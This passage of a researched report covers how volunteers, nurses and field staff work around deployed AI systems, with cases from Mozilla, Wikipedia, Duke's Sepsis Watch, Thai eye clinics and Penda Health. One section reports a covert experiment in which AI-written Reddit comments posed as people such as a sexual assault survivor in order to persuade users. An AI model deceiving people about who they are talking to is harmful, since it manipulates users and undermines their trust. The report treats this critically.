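These objections need different remedies. Mozilla could restore overwritten articles and make the bot follow a style guide, and it could easily extend the 72 hours. But a better bot might make the training problem worse, because it would leave beginners less work to practise on.

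### The November call

Mozilla devoted its community call on 19 November to translation. By then, participants were discussing a review period of seven days instead of 72 hours. One volunteer thought it should be two weeks, with an exception for urgent messages.

Several volunteers most wanted a way to opt out. Before the call, one wrote that automatic translation would make them "feel like a backup". Another asked whether an active team could have the process turned off. Mozilla apparently said no on the call, since a participant who later watched the recording wrote that they understood why there was no opt-out but disagreed.

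Michele Rodaro, who maintains the Italian articles almost alone, gave the most detailed criticism. Rodaro found the bot's translations of new articles "quite accurate". But when the bot updated existing articles, it rewrote sentences that were already fine and changed the names of menus and buttons back into English. In one article it deleted a link that Rodaro had added to explain the technical term "tenant" to less experienced users.

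One participant suggested putting such additions in the English original, and another asked whether they would help readers in every language. The suggestion makes sense for the "tenant" link, which could help beginners anywhere, but it doesn't help with the "Spam" note, which belonged only in the English version.

Rodaro had also recently found two new translators and spent a long time training them. They lost interest because the bot took over seconds after an English article appeared or changed. "What do I do with the new localizers? The bot's proofreaders?" Rodaro asked, adding that if the only person looking after Italian left, nobody would replace them. This is one person's account, and volunteers also leave for other reasons. But the Japanese leader had independently raised the same problem two weeks earlier, which makes Rodaro's account more credible.

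A participant proposed a compromise for languages with a high translation rate. Volunteers would have seven days to translate an article, and the bot would translate it only if they hadn't. Mozilla would still get every article translated, up to a week later than before, and beginners would have articles to work on. A Mozilla representative said the team was listening and promised a form for collecting suggestions.

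Two help articles and two videos followed. In *Introducing the Machine Translation documentation*, Kiki presented them as a way to clarify how contributors could work with the new system. Mozilla kept the bot translating first and volunteers reviewing afterward, the order that the volunteer had wanted to reverse. According to Mozilla's *How does Machine Translation work on SUMO?*, as it stood in May 2026, volunteers have seven days to approve, edit or reject a translation. If nobody acts, the site publishes it labeled as AI-produced. The bot's versions of archived articles still go live immediately.

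Mozilla does seem to have addressed one complaint. According to its *Understanding Machine Translation automated review process*, the bot now keeps existing translations of menu and button names when it updates an article. In newly translated articles, it leaves these names in English, which Mozilla acknowledges as a limitation.

### Mozilla's case

Mozilla's help articles can become useless when menus change, and many languages don't have enough volunteers to keep them up to date. In *What's up with SUMO* (2026), its review of the second half of 2025, Mozilla reported that "content freshness" in its core languages had risen from 38% to 96%. Few volunteer teams could have done this in months. One volunteer who criticised the bot acknowledged that it could deliver articles in many more languages, and another on the thread asked Mozilla to add minority languages.

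The bot didn't drive volunteers away in general, at least not at first. Excluding the bot's edits, revisions in languages other than English rose 37.5% from the previous half-year, to 4,807, and the number of people writing them rose 54.7%, to 314. Despite the criticisms, Rodaro made the most revisions, 819.

These figures are stronger evidence against some of the objections than others. Freshness appears to measure whether a translation is up to date with the English article, and an up-to-date translation can still be wrong. If so, an unchecked translation would count as fresh as soon as the site publishes it. The totals also combine all languages, so growth in one could hide the loss of the Japanese team. Some of the additional revisions may be volunteers correcting the bot's work, which is useful but isn't what Rodaro was training people to do.

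The number of reviewers fell by 6%, to 45. Mozilla's list of top contributors suggests that the work is very unevenly shared. Four volunteers, including Rodaro, did about 2,300 reviews, while the total for all languages was about 4,300. If both counts cover the same kind of review, these four people did more than half. If one of them leaves, the bot can still keep articles up to date, but it can't replace an experienced reviewer.

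### Where matters stood in 2026

In its review, Mozilla admitted that the change had raised concerns about "quality, trust, and the role of contributors", but it kept the system. The pressure on translators increased again from September 2026, when Firefox moved from a new release every four weeks to one every two. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) warned that new and updated articles would need translating more often and called burnout "a real risk". If an English article changes during the seven-day review, the bot replaces its old translation with a new one and the seven days start again, so a volunteer who was halfway through checking the old translation may have to start again too.

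Mozilla's *L10n Report* (2026), a newsletter for its translators, asked in August for more volunteers in some of the support site's languages. Mozilla was also giving its staff an overview of "community health" scores so they could spot struggling teams. Japanese volunteers were still translating Mozilla's documentation for web developers in May 2026, when they held their 92nd meeting to work on it, according to Mozilla Japan's *[Online] [#92] Let's Translate MDN Together! MDN Translation Community Meetup* (2026). The documentation has its own translation community, so the meeting doesn't show that the support team has recovered.

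Mozilla handles the text inside Firefox, such as menus and messages, differently, and machine-translates it only if a language team asks. According to Mozilla's *A Deep Dive Into the Evolution of Pretranslation in Pontoon* (2024), 20 teams had asked by February 2024 and none had since opted out. Reviewers approved about half of the machine translations without changes. Translations that pass automatic checks can reach users before anyone reviews them, so these teams accepted a system with even less time for review than the one that upset the Japanese translators.

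The teams' choice to use machine translation probably explains part of the difference, but the teams that asked for it presumably expected to like it. Their machine translation also mostly fills gaps and draws on each team's own past translations, whereas the bot on the support site rewrites articles that volunteers have already finished. One volunteer on the November thread complained that the support bot did not learn from corrections and would repeat its mistakes. Even so, Mozilla knew from its own experience that an opt-in system could work, and in July 2026 it was still offering one for Firefox's interface (*Firefox Release Changes and Localization*, 2026).

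If the bot were opt-in for help articles, a language with no active team might have nobody to ask for it, and its speakers would go without it. Mozilla could avoid this by leaving the bot on by default and letting active teams turn it off, or by giving those teams seven days to act before the bot does.

### How Wikipedia's editors got a trial paused

In early June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation began a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. Only readers of the mobile site who opted in would see them. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the Foundation wanted to make complex articles easier for people with different reading levels. The summaries were written by Aya, an open-weight model from Cohere.

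Wikipedia's editors hated the idea of AI-generated summaries. Their comments on the project's discussion page ranged from "Yuck" to "strongest possible oppose", according to Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause*. One feared "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation", quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The Foundation paused the trial on 11 June. It admitted that it had not consulted editors enough and said it would introduce AI features only once editors had a clear process for moderating them, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Halts AI-Generated Summaries After Editors Warn of Credibility Harm*.

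The idea of AI summaries went back to Wikimedia's 2024 conference, according to *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* (Whitwam, 2025), so there had been time to consult the editors. But the editors stopped a small trial that might have shown whether the summaries helped people who find Wikipedia hard to read. Those readers are also part of the affected community, and they were probably not well represented on a discussion page for editors.

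The Foundation still made the decision to pause, so the editors' power was mostly influence. They had three advantages over the volunteers at Reddit and Mozilla. First, they could object on a public page while the project was still a trial, and pausing a trial is much easier than withdrawing a finished feature. Second, they were numerous and nearly unanimous. Third, the Foundation depends on them to write the encyclopedia. Mozilla already had a bot that could produce a Japanese help article without its Japanese volunteers, and a threat to stop work is weaker when the organisation thinks a machine can do the work.

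### An experiment the moderators didn't know about

The moderators of r/changemyview had a clear rule, but it didn't protect their members from an unauthorized AI experiment. Over several months ending in early 2025, people who identified themselves as University of Zurich researchers used AI to post more than a thousand comments there to learn whether a model could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes how the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

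The moderators found out only when the researchers told them as a "disclosure step" in the study, according to Ho (2025). eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised in their message for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. By then, members had already talked with the accounts, and a ban could not undo that.

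The moderators did have influence afterwards. They told their members about the experiment in April 2025, and the press covered it. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said it was making formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit sided with the moderators, which was easier than in the dispute over Reddit Answers because the AI belonged to someone else.

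If the researchers had asked before posting any comments, the moderators could have suggested a study of archived conversations, like the one by OpenAI that they had accepted. The researchers would have learned less about how people respond to a model in a live argument, but the moderators could have explained that such a study would not involve lying to members about who was talking to them.

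## What do field staff do after a model is deployed?

Field staff spend much of their time making up for what a model can't do. They report words it doesn't recognise, answer questions that are too risky to leave to it, and persuade colleagues to act on its warnings. They can often correct a single answer, but other people usually decide whether to change the system. No published account of the cases below describes a nurse or volunteer with the authority to switch it off.

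Much of the evidence comes from Dennison and colleagues, who studied eight projects covering 18 languages, with between fewer than 500 and about 350,000 users each. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts, but no field staff. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the projects, although neither took part in the interviews. The study's account of what volunteers, health workers and teachers do therefore comes from their colleagues, who may not know about problems that field staff solved on the spot.

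### Words the model doesn't know

VetBot's staff noticed that farmers in Tamil Nadu used local words for "fever" that the app didn't recognise. The developers added the words to the prompt, which took almost no work. But more dialect words kept turning up, and the developers couldn't keep adding them, so they asked farmers to use "standard Tamil".

After that, the volunteers who trained farmers presumably had to teach them how to talk to the app. A farmer who doesn't realise that an ordinary word is causing the problem may get a worse answer about a sick animal.

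FarmerChat's team had more resources and found a better solution for Bhojpuri-speaking farmers in Bihar. Models handle Bhojpuri much worse than Hindi, so the team helped compile a glossary of Bhojpuri words that farmers commonly use in place of Hindi ones. The app converts these words into Hindi before the model processes the question, which was easier than training a Bhojpuri model.

The glossary still has limits. A domain expert in agriculture told Dennison and colleagues that communities everywhere have words that only people in a small area understand, and that an app as large as FarmerChat could hardly keep up with them for now. Vocabulary also differed by gender among FarmerChat's users, with women often describing farm machinery in non-technical words and men using more technical terms.

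Sometimes the model recognises the word and still gets the answer wrong. VetBot's experts found that it returned treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs. The Tamil for goat is *aadu* and for lamb *semmari aadu*, so a search for one can easily find the other. A test of the app's Tamil might miss this error because the reply could be fluent, so catching it took someone who knew both the language and the animals.

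Shiksha Copilot, which helps Indian teachers plan lessons, leaves the most local decisions to them. When a lesson covered vitamins, the model tended to suggest foods such as Caesar salad, which rural children have never eaten. The developers instructed it to use Indian examples, and domain experts divided the state of Karnataka into three regions with different food, climate and dialects. Each lesson plan now offers examples from several regions, and the teacher, who knows what people eat in the village, picks one.

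### Missing facts and late answers

About 5,000 health workers in India use the chatbot ASHABot, often to answer questions from their patients. When the state of Rajasthan introduced LADO, a scheme that pays families with a baby girl, the chatbot couldn't answer questions about it. Domain experts found the gap through user feedback and the chatbot's daily logs, and added the scheme to the documents the chatbot draws its answers from.

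This repair was much easier than the one attempted with VetBot because one entry about LADO could correct the answer for every health worker in the state, while words for "fever" vary from place to place. The experts still had to notice the gap, and a family that asked before then could have missed out on money it was entitled to.

ASHABot's developers also arranged for people to answer questions that its documents didn't cover. The chatbot sent each one over WhatsApp to several local experts, and a language model combined their replies. The experts weren't doctors, so combining their answers reduced the risk of relying on one person's mistake. But the experts had other work and often replied too late. By then the health worker had looked elsewhere or, in some cases, left the patient without guidance.

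A similar arrangement worked for CataractBot, where patients expected their own doctor to be busy and were willing to wait. The doctors had already been answering patients in WhatsApp groups, so the chatbot made an existing job easier. By contrast, ASHABot gave people a new job without the time to do it. Dennison and colleagues conclude that AI can strengthen an institution's existing capacity but can't replace missing capacity, and this contrast supports their conclusion.

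### Deciding which questions need a person

PROMPTS receives nearly 12,000 questions a day. Its classifier screens each message and sends medical or urgent ones to the human helpdesk. The language model handles about 80% of messages, which leaves roughly 2,400 a day for helpdesk staff.

The helpdesk also made the classifier possible. The roughly 100,000 messages that the team labelled by hand came from helpdesk users, so they contained the mixture of languages that mothers really use.

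Helpdesk staff mostly see the messages that the classifier sends them. If it labels an emergency as a routine question, a person may not read the message in time. PROMPTS has a second model check each reply against the question before sending it. All eight projects also analysed their logs regularly, which can improve the classifier but may come too late to help the woman who wrote the misclassified message.

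PROMPTS varied its checks by language. Its model handled Swahili well, so replies in Swahili could go straight to mothers, while the helpdesk at first checked replies in Hausa. This is a sensible way to introduce a language, because people check more replies while they still know little about the model's mistakes.

The developers would have to resume the checks whenever they changed the model, because good reason to trust one model's Hausa gives little reason to trust the next one's. Such changes do happen. PROMPTS trained its own model because the commercial ones weren't good enough and mothers needed answers straight away, but commercial models eventually became better than its Swahili model.

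### The amount of work

Checking a model can take more labour than a small organisation can sustain. Teachers had to review roughly 800 Shiksha Copilot lesson plans for each of six school grades, or about 4,800 in every state that used it. They have to repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's domain experts thought the workload threatened the project's survival, especially as it expanded into new regions.

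ReadAI, a pseudonym for a tool that assesses how well children read aloud, needed even more help. Most speech recognition software is designed to output what a speaker meant to say, but a reading test has to record the child's mistakes. Existing models also did poorly on children's voices. Field staff and partner organisations therefore helped collect about 2,500 hours of recordings from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling 33,000 samples. Each volunteer averaged about ten minutes, so finding and organising them may have been harder than the labelling.

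The team first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones. The resulting model performed poorly in the noisy places where evaluators tested children, so the team had to collect data again. Evaluators can now override the model's assessment of a child, and the developers use patterns in the errors evaluators flag to improve the model.

### The biases nobody checked

According to Dennison and colleagues, the projects took care over accuracy and obvious dangers. But none looked for subtler harms, such as prejudice based on caste, culture or identity, because the teams were short of time and resources. The projects adapted their content to local culture, such as the examples in lesson plans, but didn't check whether the models treated some groups worse than others.

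Lack of time is probably only part of the explanation. Bias is also harder to see in a single conversation than other errors are. A farmer can tell that an app hasn't understood the word for fever, and an expert reading a log can see that an answer about a benefit scheme is missing. But if a chatbot gave less encouraging advice to people with names common in a disadvantaged caste, each reply might look acceptable, and somebody would have to compare many replies to see the pattern.

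An inexpensive test would be to send the same question under different names and have people from the affected castes read the replies. The ORES engineers ran a similar test, changing only the recorded author of an edit. But people who read logs every day may not think to run such a test.

### Carrying a model's warnings at Duke

Rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina relayed a model's sepsis warnings to doctors. Sepsis occurs when an infection triggers inflammation throughout the body and organs begin to fail. Doctors can treat it if they recognise it early, but its first symptoms resemble those of many other conditions.

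Duke's own staff built a model called Sepsis Watch, which the emergency department began using on 5 November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from test results, vital signs, medicines and medical history. A tablet app shows a red card for a patient at high risk and a black card for one who already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and 14 met the criteria.

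An earlier warning system had sent so many alerts that staff grew tired of them. This time Duke gave the app to the rapid response nurses, who care for deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. To keep the workload manageable for one nurse, clinical leaders set the alert threshold to produce no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. For each red or black card, the nurse read the patient's record and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse kept track of the tests and treatments due over the next few hours.

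These calls reversed the usual chain of command. According to Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, one nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?" on learning of the plan. The nurses often didn't know the doctors they were calling, worked in another part of the hospital, and hadn't seen the patients.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, held several months after the launch. The nurses had learned to make their calls more welcome by discussing several patients from one area of the department in a single call and by not phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the patient's record to show that they had done more than read out a score.

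Hao reports that the nurses made only one call a day. It seems more likely that they grouped patients by area, since some treatments were due within three hours and new patients arrived all day.

Some doctors still complained about the calls. One described "a random call at a random time" that often contained no new information. Another told Sandhu that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This complaint is plausible because, by Sendak's description, the model's inputs included things doctors do when they already suspect an infection, such as giving antibiotics. In some calls, nurses were therefore probably telling doctors what they already suspected. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treating it.

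Nurses also had to answer doctors' questions about a model that nobody could fully explain. Duke's clinical leaders had accepted a less interpretable model to get better predictions, partly because the treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever its cause. The decision was medically reasonable, but it put nurses in a difficult position when a doctor asked why a patient who looked well had a red card. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nursing team, told *Wired* in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

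Some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse believed that the system searched medical records for keywords, which it doesn't. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told *Wired* that his team had changed its training and documentation in response to the nurses' feedback.

The doctors had the final say, and the nurses were careful to respect it. "I don't try to argue with them," one nurse told Sandhu, explaining that the doctor knew the patient while the nurse was looking at a screen. Deferring to the doctor is usually sensible. But the doctors worried, among other things, that the model raised false alarms and missed patients who later needed intensive care, and a nurse working from that screen could do little about a patient the model had missed.

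The nurses' caution may also have delayed treatment. Some waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to call, even though the model already predicted well in the first hour of a visit. If the doctor was busy resuscitating somebody, it could take another hour or two to get through. A pop-up alert would have arrived immediately, although a doctor would have been more likely to ignore it.

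### Repair work and its cost

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for the research institute Data & Society and called what the nurses did "repair work". A new technology breaks things, such as the understanding of who may tell whom what to do, and someone has to repair them before the technology can be useful. *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, an essay the institute published in 2020, adds that repair means creating new ways of working, since the old ones no longer fit.

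At Duke, much of this work was emotional. A nurse had to judge a doctor's mood, choose the moment, and present a warning without seeming to question the doctor's competence. Some doctors feared that a call would expose them to a malpractice suit if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. The nurses had to calm these fears while looking after patients elsewhere in the hospital. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work, while the people who build the model get the credit.

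Sandhu found that the nurses took pride in the role, despite its burdens, and enjoyed the detective work. One preferred it to the physical labour of the ward. They recommended recruiting nurses who wanted the job. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, which may have made the overall findings more positive. Even if the nurses enjoyed the job, they could still deserve more time or pay for it.

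Duke acted on what the nurses reported. The nurses could comment through a two-minute survey on the tablet, by email or at regular meetings. At first they had to pass reminders about treatment through a charge nurse, who managed the flow of patients into the department, but Duke soon let them phone the nurse at the patient's bedside instead. The second version of the app raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters and showed which treatments doctors had ordered as well as which were complete.

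These requests could be handled within Duke because it was both developer and deployer. The hospital estimated that staff spent about 8,000 hours getting Sepsis Watch into use, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Few clinics that rent a chatbot could spare that much staff time.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Before the launch, doctors gave antibiotics and completed two key tests within three hours in 51% of sepsis cases, according to Sendak. Managers and clinicians later said care had improved dramatically, but Duke doesn't appear to have published results from the trial it registered to measure this.

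Any improvement might also have come more from the phone calls than from the model. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins raised this possibility because regular calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds. To separate the two effects, a study would need to compare these nurses with others who made similar calls without the model's scores.

Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* notes that researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 patient visits at Summa Health, another American hospital system. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate elsewhere, but not whether the doctors there would listen to a nurse who phoned about them.

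### What nurses found in Thai eye clinics

An older trial in Thailand still provides one of the clearest examples of a problem that laboratory tests missed. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google had a model that could detect the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

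*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses in 11 clinics who used the system to screen patients' eyes. Many were keen to try it. They could usually tell that an eye looked abnormal but not how serious the damage was, and they hoped to learn from the system. Several also wanted its results as evidence for doctors who dismissed their assessments, and one said, "They don't believe us."

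The main problem was the quality of the photographs. Google had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones, since a blur or a dark patch could hide signs of disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off.

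Nurses wasted time retaking and editing pictures, and were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected one. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

None of this contradicted the laboratory result, because a model can be right about nearly every image it grades and still be of little use to a patient whose image it rejects. The nurses saw the consequences because they had to tell that patient to make another trip.

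During the study, Google changed the rule so that patients whose images the system rejected were no longer referred automatically. Instead, eye specialists began reviewing those images alongside the patients' medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This was probably safer than letting nurses overrule the system, since some of the rejected images may have hidden disease that the nurses couldn't see either. Google also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

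A larger Thai screening study of 7,651 patients ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists also read every image as a precaution. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose images the system couldn't grade. A nurse would need separate figures to know how many patients had travelled because of a bad photograph.

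### Who could correct, hold back or stop the system

Field staff's power differed widely across these cases, and seniority explains only some of the difference. ReadAI's evaluators could overrule the model, while Thai nurses with clinical training had to accept a model's rejection of a photograph.

| Field staff | Power over a single output | Who could change the system |
|---|---|---|
| VetBot volunteers | Report a mistake | Developers |
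| ReadAI evaluators | Correct or override an assessment | Developers, using the errors that evaluators flagged |
| CataractBot doctors | Correct a reply or hold it back | Developers |
| PROMPTS helpdesk | Answer medical questions and check Hausa replies before mothers saw them | Developers |
| Duke nurses | Choose when and how to pass on a warning, which a doctor could dismiss | A committee of hospital leaders, with frontline nurses also approving the second version of the app |
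| Thai nurses | Retake a rejected photograph | Google's researchers |

Letting staff hold back an answer protects people best, because staff can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. It also takes the most time, since CataractBot's doctors have to read every message while their patients wait. Correcting an answer afterwards takes less time and suits a reading test, where an evaluator is sitting with the child and can fix the result immediately. It would work much less well for PROMPTS, because a mother may act on bad advice before anyone notices it.

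Duke's nurses could informally hold back warnings by waiting before they called, though nobody seems to have intended this. Checking a chatbot's reply before sending it may prevent harm, but delaying a correct sepsis warning can harm the patient.

Users without formal authority could sometimes still reject a system. Teachers wouldn't consider Shiksha Copilot's lesson plans until they matched the government's required format, because they had to submit the plans to their supervisors, so the developers adopted the format. A farmer or a mother can also stop using a chatbot, but a developer is much more likely to miss one person quietly leaving than teachers refusing as a group.

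Stopping a system also means finding someone else to do its work. If the PROMPTS helpdesk switched off its language model because of a dangerous error, staff would face nearly 12,000 questions a day instead of about 2,400. The helpdesk would need many more people or have to leave most mothers waiting.

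## Is there measured evidence that intermediaries reduce harm?

No published study appears to have measured whether intermediaries reduce harm from deployed models. The nearest evidence comes from a Chinese trial in which a helper made no difference, two Kenyan studies of an AI assistant for clinicians, and research on medical interpreters. These give some reason to expect that trained intermediaries help, but almost no indication of how much.

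### What a fair test would be

A fair test would deploy the same model in several places, assign intermediaries to some of them at random, and compare how many users came to harm with and without one. For the chatbot in the invented example, researchers might recruit 40 clinics and give half of them a health worker who reads the conversations, explains the chatbot's limits to patients and reports its mistakes to the company.

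The company would have to keep any resulting fixes out of the other 20 clinics until the trial ended. If it taught the chatbot what "the baby is on the road" means and updated it at every clinic, patients in both groups would benefit and the trial could miss the effect. The researchers would also have to look for harm themselves, for instance by phoning every patient. Clinics with someone whose job is to notice mistakes will report more of them, so counting reports could make the intermediaries look harmful.

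### A chatbot with and without a helper

One trial comes close to this design. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,138 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China to three groups. One group used a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, another used it with guidance from a medical assistant, and the third didn't use it. The chatbot asked about the patient's symptoms and history and wrote a report for the specialist.

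Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, 3.17 minutes when they had used it with an assistant, and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. The two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly in consultation length, patients' ratings of the visit, or doctors' ratings of the reports. With nearly 700 people in each group, the assistant is unlikely to have changed the average consultation length by more than about 20 seconds.

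The assistants apparently didn't save the doctors time, but the trial didn't measure harm to patients. The assistants mainly offered technical support. Patients had to be able to communicate by mobile phone to take part, which probably excluded some of those who most needed help. The developers had also stopped changing the chatbot before the trial, so an assistant who noticed a mistake couldn't have had it corrected.

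Intermediaries had probably done much of their work already, because the developers had refined the chatbot with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces. The developers then compared it with a copy fine-tuned on recordings of local consultations. On 300 simulated patients, experts rated the original's diagnoses 4.67 out of 5 and the copy's 2.47. The copy reproduced local doctors' bad habits, such as failing to suggest necessary tests. Recordings of a community therefore seem a poor substitute for asking its members what they need. But the comparison didn't include a chatbot built without community advice, so it can't show how much the advice helped.

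### Coaching at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but can disregard its advice.

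Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

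The intermediaries in this study were selected clinicians at each clinic who explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached their colleagues to use it. Penda introduced this coaching in March 2025 as part of what it called "active deployment", after finding that clinicians were often ignoring good advice a month into the study. Penda also tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved, told clinicians how they compared with others, and praised those who did well.

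| Type of error | Reduction in the first month, before coaching | Reduction from March, during coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Clinicians with the tool also seem to have heeded more warnings over time. For clinicians without it, Penda ran the tool in the background and hid the results. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

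Coaching probably contributed to the improvement, but these figures don't isolate its effect. During the first month, Penda also changed the tool's instructions so that it stopped asking for tests the clinics couldn't do, and fixed a fault that delayed its warnings. Faster warnings alone could have prevented some errors, because a warning is hard to act on once the clinician has explained the treatment and sent the patient to the pharmacy. Clinicians also had a month to practise. The margins of error for the two periods overlap for all four types of error, so chance may also explain part of the change.

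Penda made some of these repairs because clinicians had complained and its staff had watched them work. So even if the repairs explain the whole improvement, the people who carried information back from the clinics deserve some of the credit.

Clinicians in the comparison group had neither the tool nor coaching in how to use it, so the 16% and 13% measure the combined effect of the two. Penda could have separated the two effects by coaching a random half of the clinicians who had the tool. Research on Sepsis Watch also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the nurses' calls.

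### Better decisions, similar outcomes

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. When the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre called the trial one of the first randomised tests of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

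The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, and the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result probably changed because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. Kawangware, for example, contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. Neither result is good evidence that the tool changed the failure rate.

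The same trial found clear improvements in the clinicians' recorded decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool.

These findings are compatible because most mistakes in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. If treatment errors caused all of those failures and the tool prevented 13% of them, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall to 10. Under the same assumptions, detecting the smaller fall would take well over 100,000 patients, and a trial of intermediaries could easily need as many.

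Some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure, also take longer than 14 days to appear. And a rare success barely changes the failure rate among thousands of patients, even if it matters a great deal to one family. For example, Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinical officer named Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

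A lack of coaching might explain the disappointing result. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of its red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. A good coach might well have persuaded them to follow more of it.

The earlier study did include coaching, but it didn't find significantly better outcomes for patients either. About eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The trial began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's control group may have already used the tool and received coaching, which would make any difference between the groups smaller.

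### What interpreters' mistakes suggest

Medical interpreting offers the closest direct comparison of trained intermediaries, untrained ones and none. In a 2012 study, Flores and colleagues analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors and judged which could have affected the child's care.

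| Interpreter | Visits | Share of errors that could have affected care |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained | 27 | 22% |
| None | 10 | 20% |

Training seemed to matter a great deal. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, 2% of errors could have affected care, compared with 12% among those with less. Those with more training also made fewer errors overall, with a median of 12 compared with 33. Years of experience made no significant difference.

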